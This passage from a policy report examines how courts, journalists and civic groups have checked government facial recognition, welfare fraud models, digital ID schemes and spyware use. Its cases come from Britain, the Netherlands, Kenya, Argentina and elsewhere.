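The reasoning still applies to Georgia, Hungary and Britain, which remain parties to the convention. The Democracy Research Institute argues that Georgia's ministerial orders are too vague to meet the convention's requirement that law be accessible and foreseeable.

### Britain: clearer rules and far more scanning

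South Wales Police scanned faces in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was present both times. He was not on a watchlist, and the system almost immediately deleted the face templates of people who did not match. He could still challenge the scanning in court without waiting for a false match or a fine.

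In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the rules on facial recognition left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found the force's data protection assessment deficient because it had wrongly assumed that the rules were adequate. The court further found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not release the police from their duty to check.

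The court objected to the framework around the technology, which the police could fix by writing better rules. It did not find the scanning itself disproportionate. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, published national guidance on watchlists and locations in 2022, and use then grew quickly. London's Metropolitan Police reported 203 live deployments and 962 resulting arrests in the year to September 2025. It scanned more than 3 million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely, but they are a reason to keep testing for it.

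A low rate of false alerts does little to help the people who are wrongly flagged. In 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, after a false facial recognition match. They asked him for fingerprints. Thompson showed identity documents and was able to leave after about half an hour. He later challenged the force's policy in the High Court.

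Retrospective searches have had weaker controls. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the match threshold for searches of the national police database after tests showed more false matches for women and for Black and Asian people. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Police thus made a policy choice about who would bear the errors, without a public debate or a vote in parliament.

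At the start of 2026, England and Wales had no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Forces relied on their general policing powers, guidance, and data protection, equality and human rights law. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. In a bill introduced in February 2025, it also proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity at protests in areas that police designate. The proposal is narrower than Georgia's general mask ban, but it would also make demonstrators easier for cameras to identify.

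### The offence and the chance to object

The choice of database explains more of the contrast between these countries than differences in software, which explain little. A British officer running a live search needs a reason, at least on paper, to put each person on the watchlist, whereas a Georgian operator can start with an unknown face and find a name in the civil registry. British police also run retrospective searches, however, so the countries differ more in what their governments permit than in what their equipment can do.

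The harm facial recognition causes depends most on why the police are searching. London's live deployments mainly look for people wanted for ordinary crimes or subject to court orders, and most errors affect people like Thompson, who can clear them up. In Georgia and Russia, the police were looking for people because of how they had protested. More accurate software would have made this misuse worse, since each additional correct match could lead to another punishment for peaceful assembly. Limiting facial recognition to suspected offences gives protesters no protection if parliament can make it an offence to stand in the road or wear a mask. Limiting it to a list of serious crimes would protect them better, but Hungary's parliament removed such a limit in one day.

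A fair hearing can correct a false match or reduce a disproportionate fine. Georgian protesters mainly needed their fines reduced, but they got neither remedy. Glukhin won both arguments, but it took almost four years and Russia ignored the court's judgment. Bridges won a ruling that the British police obeyed, but the result was a better-regulated system that scans millions of people. Legal challenges in Britain have influenced how police use facial recognition much more than how often they use it.

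In Hungary, the courts did not protect participants. They went unpunished in 2025 even though the Supreme Court had confirmed the ban, probably because the turnout was too large for police to enforce it. In 2026, after an election had changed the government, police allowed the march although the ban was still in law. Neither the turnout nor the election changed the facial recognition power, so people at the next small demonstration that a government bans may have much less protection.

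## What independent courts can and cannot stop

Ed Bridges and Nikolay Glukhin both won their cases over facial recognition, but the British police kept using it under better rules and Russia ignored the judgment against it. A ruling is one step in judicial control of a government system. Before a court can rule, someone needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim. The court must also get the government to disclose how the system works, and must understand what it receives. After the ruling, the court must be willing to suspend the system, and the government must obey.

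### Where a case can fail

Many cases never start because the victims don't know that software was involved, or because each has lost too little to make suing worthwhile. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009), modelled this decision for victims of state violence. Suppose that the state takes something worth k from a person. A court can restore a share β of it, the person thinks there is a probability q that the court is effective, and going to court costs d. The person sues only if

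qβk > d.

The smallest loss worth suing over is therefore d/(qβ), the cost of a case divided by the product of the chance that the court is effective and the share of the loss it can restore. If a case costs €2,000 and a court can restore 80% of the loss, a victim who thinks the court has a 50% chance of being effective will sue over losses above €5,000. If the chance is 10%, the loss must exceed €25,000. At either chance, an agency that wrongly takes €1,000 from each of 10,000 people would face no individual lawsuits, although it has taken €10 million. An organisation that can sue on behalf of all of them pays the cost only once, so rules on who can sue for a group matter more for automated administration than for most other kinds of government wrongdoing.

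Disclosure fails when the government claims that the software is a trade secret, as Telangana did, or that publishing the method would help people evade it. A court can limit the damage by letting an expert inspect the code in confidence, or by treating the secrecy as a reason to rule against the government. The English Court of Appeal did the latter when it found that a manufacturer's confidentiality did not excuse the police from checking for bias.

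Even with full access to a system, few judges can read its source code, and the engineers who understand it best usually work for the agency or its supplier. Records of what the system did are easier to check than its code. For example, anyone can compare a log of police searches with the list of people the police were allowed to search for.

Courts find it harder to suspend a system as it grows, because stopping it disrupts more lives. The Kenyan judge found the launch of the health insurance scheme unconstitutional but left it running, with more than 18.7 million people enrolled. A government that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to enrol people quickly.

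Ritter (2010), in *Conflict Processes and Courts*, concluded from a game-theoretic model and international data for 1990 to 2004 that an autonomous court restrains the authorities only if they expect others to punish them for ignoring it. A government can also comply with a ruling but provide little remedy, as happened with many of the ration cards that India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to verify.

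### Courts and torture across countries

Political scientists have studied courts' effect on torture and other state violence in far more depth than their effect on government software. Powell and Staton examined countries from 1987 to 2000, using five measures of how effective the judiciary was. They jointly estimated whether a state had fully ratified the UN Convention Against Torture and whether it tortured. They counted torture as systematic when sources reported at least 50 incidents in a year.

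The paper reports the probability that a state ratifies and tortures, and the probability that it tortures without ratifying. Adding the two gives the total probability of torture in an otherwise average country.

| Measure of judicial effectiveness | Systematic torture, weak courts | Systematic torture, strong courts | Any torture, weak courts | Any torture, strong courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
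| Share of money not held as cash | 68% | 50% | 95% | 92% |
| Expert rating of law and order | 76% | 58% | 99% | 86% |
| Cingranelli and Richards | 43% | 33% | 97% | 94% |
| Tate and Keith | 52% | 43% | 95% | 93% |
| Howard and Carey | 42% | 34% | 95% | 89% |

Systematic torture is 8 to 18 percentage points less common in countries with strong courts, but most of these countries still had at least one reported case of torture. If the same pattern holds for government AI, independent courts would reduce large-scale abuse much more than isolated abuse. The comparison may understate the courts' effect because torture is more likely to be detected where courts are strong.

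People keep more of their money in banks when they trust the law to protect it, so the first measure reflects that trust without depending on anyone's opinion of the government's human rights record. The last three measures come from the US State Department's annual human rights reports, and an official who has just described torture in a country may also be inclined to describe its judges as weak. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that the law and order rating can be fairly high in an orderly society without independent courts, such as Cuba.

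Statistical significance is also a weak test, since a factor can pass it and still do little to predict which countries will be repressive. Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, therefore tested how well the usual explanations predict cases that were not used to fit the statistical model. In cross-validation, researchers split the data into parts, fit the model to all but one part and predict repression in the part they left out. They repeat this until they have left out each part once, then check whether adding a factor reduces the errors. Hill and Jones also used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can detect thresholds and combinations of factors that a simple regression misses.

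Few factors improved predictions of repression much, but features of the legal system, including judicial independence, did impressively well. Democratic institutions predicted some kinds of repression far better than others. Hill and Jones attribute this to overlapping definitions. A country that jails opposition candidates scores badly on both democracy and repression, so the democracy score partly measures repression.

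Neither study shows that courts cause restraint. A government that plans to torture may replace the judges first, in which case the plan leads to both the weak courts and the torture. Powell and Staton accounted for democracy, armed conflict, population and state power, and got similar results when they added national income, so these factors are unlikely to explain the whole association between weak courts and torture. But adjusting for known differences cannot rule out that a government's intentions caused both.

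Applying the results to AI requires extrapolation. Courts may find automated administration easier to control than torture, because torture happens out of sight, while an automated debt arrives in a letter that the victim can show to a judge. Secret surveillance is more like torture in this respect.

### Which written protections matter

Written guarantees of judicial independence may not make judges more independent in practice, though a government that wanted stronger courts would probably begin with the constitution. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton compared 13 measures of judicial independence and found that some of those based on written rules were negatively related to independence in judges' behavior. The measures based on written rules also did not agree well with one another. An influential earlier study had linked written judicial independence to stronger political rights. When Ríos-Figueroa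 and Staton used statistical estimates to fill in missing data for some countries, that link shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A rule's effect may depend on the rules around it. Life tenure protects judges from dismissal, including any loyalists a president appoints. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) tested combinations of constitutional protections and found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and that these rules worked together. Other provisions, such as a general declaration that the courts are independent, had no detectable effect of their own.

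Even good rules for selecting judges can fail. To limit political interference, a commission in the Philippines draws up shortlists of judges for the president. In *Judicial Independence in Illiberal Regimes*, Olsowski (2023) followed candidates for lower and mid-level courts from the decision to apply to appointment, and found that factors other than merit influenced every stage.

### How officials work around independent judges

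Olsowski also studied what Philippine officials did when they could not count on a judge. He used appointment dates to infer which judges were likely to favour the government, then compared extrajudicial killings between areas. There were more killings where independent judges sat. He argues that officials answer both to a ruler who wants repression and to judges who may refuse to imprison the ruler's opponents, and that killing a suspect lets officials avoid the courtroom.

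The places compared may differ in crime, policing or local politics as well as in their judges. If Olsowski is right, however, a fall in political imprisonment could be a misleading sign of progress. Ritter reached a related conclusion with a model in which courts can make repression less likely but more severe when it occurs. Opposition groups that expect a court to protect them may also make bolder demands, which gives the government more reason to use force.

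Neither study concerns AI, but police who must justify using facial recognition to a judge could similarly switch to a method that leaves less evidence. They might use the software to find a protester and then tell the court that an officer recognised the face, or avoid court altogether and pressure the person's employer. Neither practice would show up in a count of searches or prosecutions.

### SyRI: a secret risk model

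SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit, tax and labour law fraud. Municipalities and agencies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to combine their records on matters such as people's jobs, taxes, property, housing and fines. If the software found an increased risk, the minister sent the agencies a risk report, which marked a person or company as worth investigating. The people concerned received no separate notice. They could ask whether they were in the register of reports, but they had to suspect it first.

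The method was in use for years before Parliament gave SyRI an explicit legal basis in January 2014. In 2005, a project called Waterproof compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their declared living situation. Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects. They completed 21 of these, and 19 of those concentrated on particular neighbourhoods.

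Five organisations and two writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The organisations did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because people were not notified. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, submitted a brief about the danger to poor people, according to the American Society of International Law.

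The Dutch state explained the procedure behind SyRI, its fraud-detection system, to the court but withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour if they knew them. The judges therefore could not verify what kind of technology SyRI was, or whether it discriminated against residents of the poor areas where officials used it. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) reports that the court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court therefore ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

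The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the judgment left the government free to combine records under a better law. That same year, the government introduced a broader bill on data sharing between public bodies, which critics nicknamed Super SyRI. The Senate passed it in June 2024.

### Huduma Namba: a missing assessment

In 2018, Kenya's government amended the law on registering persons to create the legal basis for a national digital identity scheme, Huduma Namba. The amendment raised fears that officials would collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. Challengers to the scheme included the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers. The High Court barred the collection of both DNA and GPS coordinates as an intrusion on privacy (Afronomicslaw, 2022), but it let the scheme continue provided the state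 regulated it properly.

The interior ministry began rolling out the cards in November 2020. By then Kenya had a Data Protection Act, and section 31 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ministry had not done one. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai took the ministry to court.

The case required almost no technical evidence because the absence of a required document was enough to decide it. In October 2021, the High Court of Kenya (2021) quashed the decision to roll out the cards. ARTICLE 19's *Consortium calls for reforms in implementation of Kenya’s digital ID* (2021) reports that the court also rejected the government's reading of the Act and applied the Act to personal data that officials had collected before it took effect. The government had to carry out an assessment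 before issuing cards.

By that point the government had spent 10 billion shillings (about US$90 million) and issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. It asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order, but the judges refused because it was already complying and had applied too late, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

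After a new president took office in 2022, his government replaced Huduma Namba with a similar scheme called Maisha Namba. In December 2023 the High Court halted that too, again because there was no impact assessment. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes the earlier ruling as the beginning of the end for Huduma Namba, but the ruling evidently did not lead the ministry to do the assessment first the next time. The court lifted its order in early 2024, and the state has since issued Maisha cards.

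A Kenyan court went further against a private company with the same omission. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, which had scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to delete the data permanently, allAfrica reported. Courts will probably always find it easier to order the deletion of a company's database, which inconveniences its investors, than of a population register, which could leave millions of people without valid papers.

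### Buenos Aires: what the search records revealed

The city of Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives. The law allowed searches only for people on a national list of about 40,000 wanted by the courts. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that database errors led to 140 police checks or arrests before the city switched the system off in March 2020 because of the pandemic. One man spent six days in detention because someone had entered his identity number in the record of a wanted man with the same name. The face match could have been accurate in such a case, because the error was in the database.

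ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, challenged the system through an amparo, a fast-track constitutional action. The first judge refused to suspend it. ODIA won on appeal, and the case went to Judge Roberto Gallardo, who suspended the system in April 2022 and ordered the authorities to produce evidence. La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported that a higher court took him off the case in July. The case continued under Elena Liberatori, who ruled in September that the city had introduced the system without properly protecting residents' rights.

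The authorities had also made about 10 million requests for personal data, or 250 for every person on the fugitive list, which was far more damaging evidence than the 140 errors. According to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court*, they accessed the biometric records of seven million people, including the president and Supreme Court judges. CELS, a human rights organisation that took part in the case, said the system had illegally searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list (Canal Abierto, *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño*, 2023). Investigators found this by comparing records, without having to examine the face-matching algorithm.

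In April 2023 the appeal court upheld Liberatori's decision (CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the*, 2023). It barred the city from restarting the system until it had met several conditions, including an audit, a working oversight mechanism and a privacy impact assessment. Ten months later the parties still could not agree on how to carry out the audit, so a court kept the suspension and told them to settle on an institutional framework and a budget (Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*).

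The system was still off in August 2026, and the city's legislature had not yet set up the required oversight commission, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. Delay has worked against the city because the court put the burden on it to show that it was ready. If the court had let the system run while the parties discussed the audit, the city would have had a strong incentive to prolong those discussions.

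However, the order covers only the capital. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) describes several Argentine provinces adopting similar systems despite the suspension there. JURIST reports that a national rule of May 2024 also lets the federal police monitor social media without a judge's permission.

### Are courts too late and too deferential?

Critics of judicial control argue that even independent courts act after most of the harm has happened and then defer to the government on anything important. The first criticism has a good deal of support. The SyRI judgment came six years after the system got its legal basis and almost two years after the claimants sued. The Kenyan court stopped the card roll-out within 11 months, but the state had already issued over 10 million cards. In Buenos Aires, the court suspended the system three years after its launch, when it had already been off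 for two years. The suspension therefore prevented a restart but did nothing for the people the police had already stopped.

Courts can move faster when the claimant knows about the system and stopping it causes little disruption. A city employee in Buenos Aires won a temporary order against compulsory facial recognition for staff attendance soon after the city introduced it (Marval's *Limits on Using Facial Recognition for Public Employees*). The court told the city to offer another way of signing in, which was easy to arrange. Suspending a benefit system is harder because people still need their payments, but a judge could order the agency to keep paying while the case continues.

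The criticism that courts defer to governments is only partly right. The three courts accepted that governments may fight fraud, issue identity cards and look for fugitives, and objected mainly to the lack of safeguards. The Kenyan court went further by banning the collection of DNA and GPS data, which permanently removed part of the scheme. Courts in the same country can also differ sharply. In the Netherlands, judges in The Hague struck down SyRI only a few months after the Council of State finally abandoned the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit.

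One likely reason is that the courts had to answer different questions. Parents in the benefits scandal brought separate disputes about their own paperwork, and the judges in each case applied what they took to be a strict law. The SyRI claimants challenged the law behind SyRI and could describe its effect on everyone. The Buenos Aires judges likewise considered 10 million data requests together, whereas a judge hearing one wrongful arrest case would have seen a clerical error.

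These three cases also show courts at their best, because the claimants won and the governments broadly complied. Unsuccessful claims attract less attention, and claims that nobody brings leave no record. A government that carries out a proper assessment, publishes its rules and keeps tidy logs would have a good chance of winning such a case, even if it used the system for a purpose that harms many people.

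## How journalists and civic groups find hidden errors and abuse

Before a court can stop a faulty system, someone has to notice the fault, but each person it harms usually sees only one decision. A family that loses its food card gets one letter, which may look the same whether the cause was a typing error, a change in the rules or a false match. An adviser who has read 50 such letters is much more likely to work out the cause.

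Unequal treatment is even harder to see, because people can see it only by comparing groups. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 5% of native speakers and 10% of everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need the records of about 430 people from each group. Few legal advice offices see that many comparable cases, and the people who come to them are not a random sample.

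### Complaints, records and rebuilt models

Collecting complaints takes few resources and often shows how an error arises. In Telangana, a charity traced the owner of one car and found that the software had confused two men's names. But complaints do not show how common an error is, because people whose cases went well rarely write in. Reporters also need the total number of decisions to work that out, and usually only the agency has it.

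Freedom of information laws let journalists and civic groups ask for such totals, along with contracts, lists of variables and internal evaluations. Agencies often refuse, arguing as they do in court that disclosure would help people evade detection or would reveal trade secrets. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam shared the code of its fraud model.

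If an agency withholds its model, reporters can sometimes rebuild it from the same data, as Lighthouse later did with Kenya's health insurance formula. Although Lighthouse had only a copy of that model, it could check the predictions against the true values. In Rotterdam, reporters had the original model but did not know who had broken the rules, so they could see which people the model rated as suspicious but not how often it was wrong about each group.

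### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had inspectors in their homes going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. The city could cut a person's benefit or demand money back over small errors.

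The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship, whether the person played sports, and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. About 20 of the inputs concerned language.

#### How the reporters got the model

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city first sent them the source code, the list of variables and its own evaluations. It released the trained model only after months of negotiation and facing possible court action. It refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. Officials had accidentally left the underlying records, without names or phone numbers, in the file with the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are much less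 forthcoming.

#### What they tested

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and assigns each person a number. The model had 500 trees, each of which corrected some of the errors of the trees before it, and it added their numbers to produce the score. It was trained on past investigations that officials had labelled as fraud or no fraud.

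The reporters counted a person as flagged if the score was in the top tenth of the training data. In the simpler of two comparisons, they used the real records to compare groups, such as parents and people with no children. This shows who gets flagged, but parents may also differ in age or income. In the other, they made two copies of every record that differed only in the trait of interest and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores must come from that trait.

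In the real records, parents were almost 1.7 times as common among those flagged as in the full data. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

| Comparison | Records used | Relative chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Financial problems, compared with none | Real | More than 2 times |
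| Women, compared with men | Altered copies | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch, compared with good Dutch | Altered copies | 2.2 times |
| Mothers with financial problems, compared with men with the opposite traits | Altered copies | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers, compared with single Dutch men | Altered copies | More than 5 times |

Changing a person's sex moved the average score by only about 0.02. The city investigated people who scored above a cut-off, so even a small shift can push many people over it. An evaluation of average scores alone would have missed most of the effect.

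#### Accuracy and limits

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 breaches instead of 210, and 685 people would have been investigated with no breach found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". This is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for such intrusive checks.

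Age was by far the most important input to the model, and young people had higher scores. Those higher scores were based on very little data, because the training set contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The disparities do not prove that the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. These groups might have broken the reporting rules more often, or earlier investigators might have checked them more closely and so found more violations. The reporters could not test either explanation because the city withheld the fraud labels. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin, an objection that would apply even if the model were accurate.

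Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the biases could have been spotted before launch by examining the model's categories. The 20 language variables should have raised concern. But a list of variables could not have shown that poor Dutch language skills more than doubled a person's chance of being flagged, while having one child made little difference by itself. The city confirmed that it never used a test its programmers had written to detect such disparities.

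The city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to a WIRED article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. Lighthouse did not publish its findings until March 2023. The city accepted them, said its own tests had led to similar conclusions and promised a more transparent replacement, but declined to share details of the new model. The investigation's main contribution was to show the public how the old model had treated people.

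### Whether governments respond to the press

The best evidence that publicity changes what governments do comes from studies of food relief and corruption. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, start with a politician who helps people only to win re-election. This politician chooses the effort e that maximises

P(e, m)Ω − e,

where P is the probability of winning, m is the level of media activity and Ω is the value of holding office. Effort wins votes only if voters learn about it. More media activity therefore makes each unit of effort more rewarding, and the politician does more.

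A study of 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992 tested whether state governments responded more to failed harvests and flood-damaged crops where newspaper circulation was higher. In a state with median circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was 2.28%. The response to flood damage was also stronger where people bought more newspapers. Across all years, 1% more circulation was associated with 2.4% more food distribution and 5.5% more spending on disaster relief. State income had no detectable effect.

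People in states with better schools might both read more and demand more from their governments. Besley and Burgess compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states. They also detected an effect only for newspapers in regional languages, not for those in Hindi or English. Better schooling would probably have raised the circulation of all three, so it is a less likely explanation. Regional papers are also the most likely to cover a local flood and to reach the people who need relief.

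#### Published audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors worked in each for about ten days, and the government published the main findings. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. Some were audited before the election and others after it. Because the lottery decided the timing, the later group shows how voters treated similar mayors without seeing audit findings.

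On average, mayors audited before the election did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Voters punished mayors who turned out to be more corrupt than expected and rewarded honest ones, so the two effects partly offset each other in the average.

- With two violations, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or 17%.
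- With three violations, the cut was almost 14 points.
- With two violations and one local radio station, it was 11 points.
- With no violations and a local radio station, the chance rose by 17 points.

The lottery did not determine which towns had a radio station, so part of the radio effect could come from other features of those towns. Ferraz and Finan found similar results after controlling for education, urbanisation, political competition and other media. Radio is a plausible source of the effect, since few Brazilians in small towns read newspapers. Many stations also run call-in shows where listeners complain about public services, so they can gather cases as well as publicise them.

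#### How far this applies to software

People can see a drought without investigative reporting, so Indian newspapers mainly had to tell readers how the government was responding. A reporter covering a welfare model must first establish that anything is wrong. That takes skill, time and a legal budget, none of which newspaper circulation measures. In Brazil, trained auditors with access to the accounts did the investigating, and a fake receipt is much easier to explain on the radio than a biased ranking.

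The victims' voting power differs too. In Besley and Burgess's model, politicians work harder when the vulnerable group is larger and more likely to vote. A failed harvest can affect much of a state, while fraud-detection software may harm a few thousand people scattered across a city and unpopular with other voters. The press probably makes governments more willing to correct software, but there is no good reason to expect effects as large as those in India or Brazil.

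### How spyware disables this check

Journalists can collect cases only if people are willing to talk to them, and phone spyware makes talking riskier. Spyware is software that an attacker secretly installs on a phone. It can record calls, switch on the microphone and copy messages and emails. Encrypted messaging does not help much, because the spyware reads messages on the phone itself, where the owner sees them unencrypted. Some attacks are "zero-click", meaning they work without the owner opening a link or making any other mistake.

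A hacked phone can expose everyone who has written to the reporter who owns it, including people who stopped months earlier. A welfare official who hears about the hack cannot find out whether the attacker saw the official's name, so the safe choice is to say nothing more. Researchers don't know how many sources go silent for this reason, because calls that were never made are very hard to count.

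Even a moderate loss of trust could end an investigation that depends on many cases. Suppose that a reporter needs letters from 20 families to show a pattern and asks 30. If each family agrees with probability 0.8, the reporter has a 97% chance of getting enough. If fear lowers the probability to 0.5, the chance is 5%. (This assumes that the families decide independently. In practice, one frightened family may warn the others.)

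#### Confirmed cases

Forensic researchers identify spyware from the traces it leaves on a device. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phones of two journalists whom Apple had warned on 29 April 2025, and confirmed that attackers had used Paragon's Graphite spyware. One of the journalists, Ciro Pellegrino, works for the news site Fanpage in Italy, an established democracy with independent courts.

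In October 2026, Citizen Lab revealed a new method that attackers had used to target Qatar-based Al Jazeera with spyware. The attackers bought online advertisements through a company called Discover-Tech, and merely displaying one could infect a selected device with spyware from the Israeli firm Candiru. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that the advertisements infected devices used by at least 45 journalists. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) gives 45 as the number of devices targeted, and fewer infections may have been confirmed. Heer (2026), in *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware*, quotes Citizen Lab as saying that the method did infect Al Jazeera devices, so only the number of infections is in doubt.

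In Serbia, Amnesty International found that police unlocked journalist Slaviša Milanov's phone in 2024 and that someone installed spyware on it while they held it. In early 2025, two reporters from BIRN, an investigative network, received links to Pegasus, spyware that its Israeli maker, NSO Group, says it sells only to governments. The range of targets has since widened. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) counts at least 14 people targeted in 2026, including activists and opposition politicians, around the time of local elections in March. Pegasus also infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports the student protests. Apple sent a spyware warning to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. Such a warning is strong evidence of an attempted infection but does not prove that the attempt succeeded. *Pegasus, NoviSpy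 variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, considers this the country's biggest wave of spyware yet.

Citizen Lab's *Targeted Threats* lists 35 journalists and members of civil society in El Salvador whose phones Pegasus infected between July 2020 and November 2021. In January 2026, Citizen Lab reported that Jordan's security services had used a different tool, made by Cellebrite, to extract data from activists' phones. That tool requires physical possession of the phone, so the phone's owner at least has reason to be suspicious.

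Strong institutions do not prevent all spyware attacks, and a foreign spyware customer can spy on a newsroom even where the local courts are good. Counts of known cases cannot show where attacks are most common, because a case is recorded only if the victim suspects something and gets the phone to a specialist. Institutions may matter more after an attack. In Poland, for example, a new parliament investigated the previous government's use of spyware.

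#### Where AI comes in

Most spyware gets into a phone through flaws in ordinary software and copies what it finds, without using AI. AI becomes useful afterwards, when someone has to go through the material. If 45 phones each recorded ten hours of sound a day, listening to it all would take 56 people working eight-hour shifts. Speech recognition can turn the recordings into text, and a language model can translate the text, search it for mentions of a leaked document and list possible sources of the leak. Face recognition can identify people in photographs.

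Traces on a hacked phone rarely show what the attacker later did with the data, so there is little public evidence of how often governments use AI to search what they take from reporters' phones. But using AI this way removes a practical limit that used to protect minor sources. An agency short of analysts would have read the editor's messages and ignored those of a clerk in a benefits office.

### Exposure without anyone to act on it

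In Besley and Burgess's model, a politician who is certain to win makes no effort, however active the press is. News of a failing benefits formula can then lead to a fix only through a court, a foreign donor or the politician's conscience. Damaging news coverage could hurt the Brazilian mayors because their elections were competitive. The 17% cut in their chances of re-election implies that only about 41% of similar mayors would have been re-elected without the news.

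Whitten-Woodring (2009), in *Watchdog or Lapdog?*, found that freer media were associated with greater government respect for people's physical safety only in the most democratic countries. In the most autocratic ones, freer media were associated with less respect. Detection bias could explain part of the second result, since freer media may report abuses that would otherwise go unrecorded. A government that cannot be voted out may also respond to criticism with more violence.

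Nord, Lundstedt and Lindberg (2024) conclude in *Media Freedom, Democracy, and Security* that media freedom is necessary but not sufficient for reducing repression. Their evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because some autocracies with little media freedom have relatively low levels of political killing and torture. These governments may have frightened or watched their critics so effectively that they seldom need violence.

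Exposing abuse can also take a long time to have an effect. The Wilson Quarterly describes how journalism in Mexico became more dangerous as reporters became more persistent. Even so, their coverage of scandals helped discredit the ruling party, which lost the presidency in 2000 after more than 70 years. Ugandan reporters have been just as bold in covering human rights abuses, but Yoweri Museveni has held power since 1986.

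Publicity about surveillance may help a government that wants people to feel watched. In Georgia, one civil servant stopped protesting partly because he had heard that cameras were identifying people. An accurate article about those cameras could have had the same effect on its readers. Reporters can reduce this risk by explaining a system's limits, such as how often it fails on blurred footage or how few officers are available to check its matches. This works only if the system has such limits, and in Georgia the cameras worked well enough for the police to fine people repeatedly.

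## Oversight by parliaments, auditors and data protection authorities

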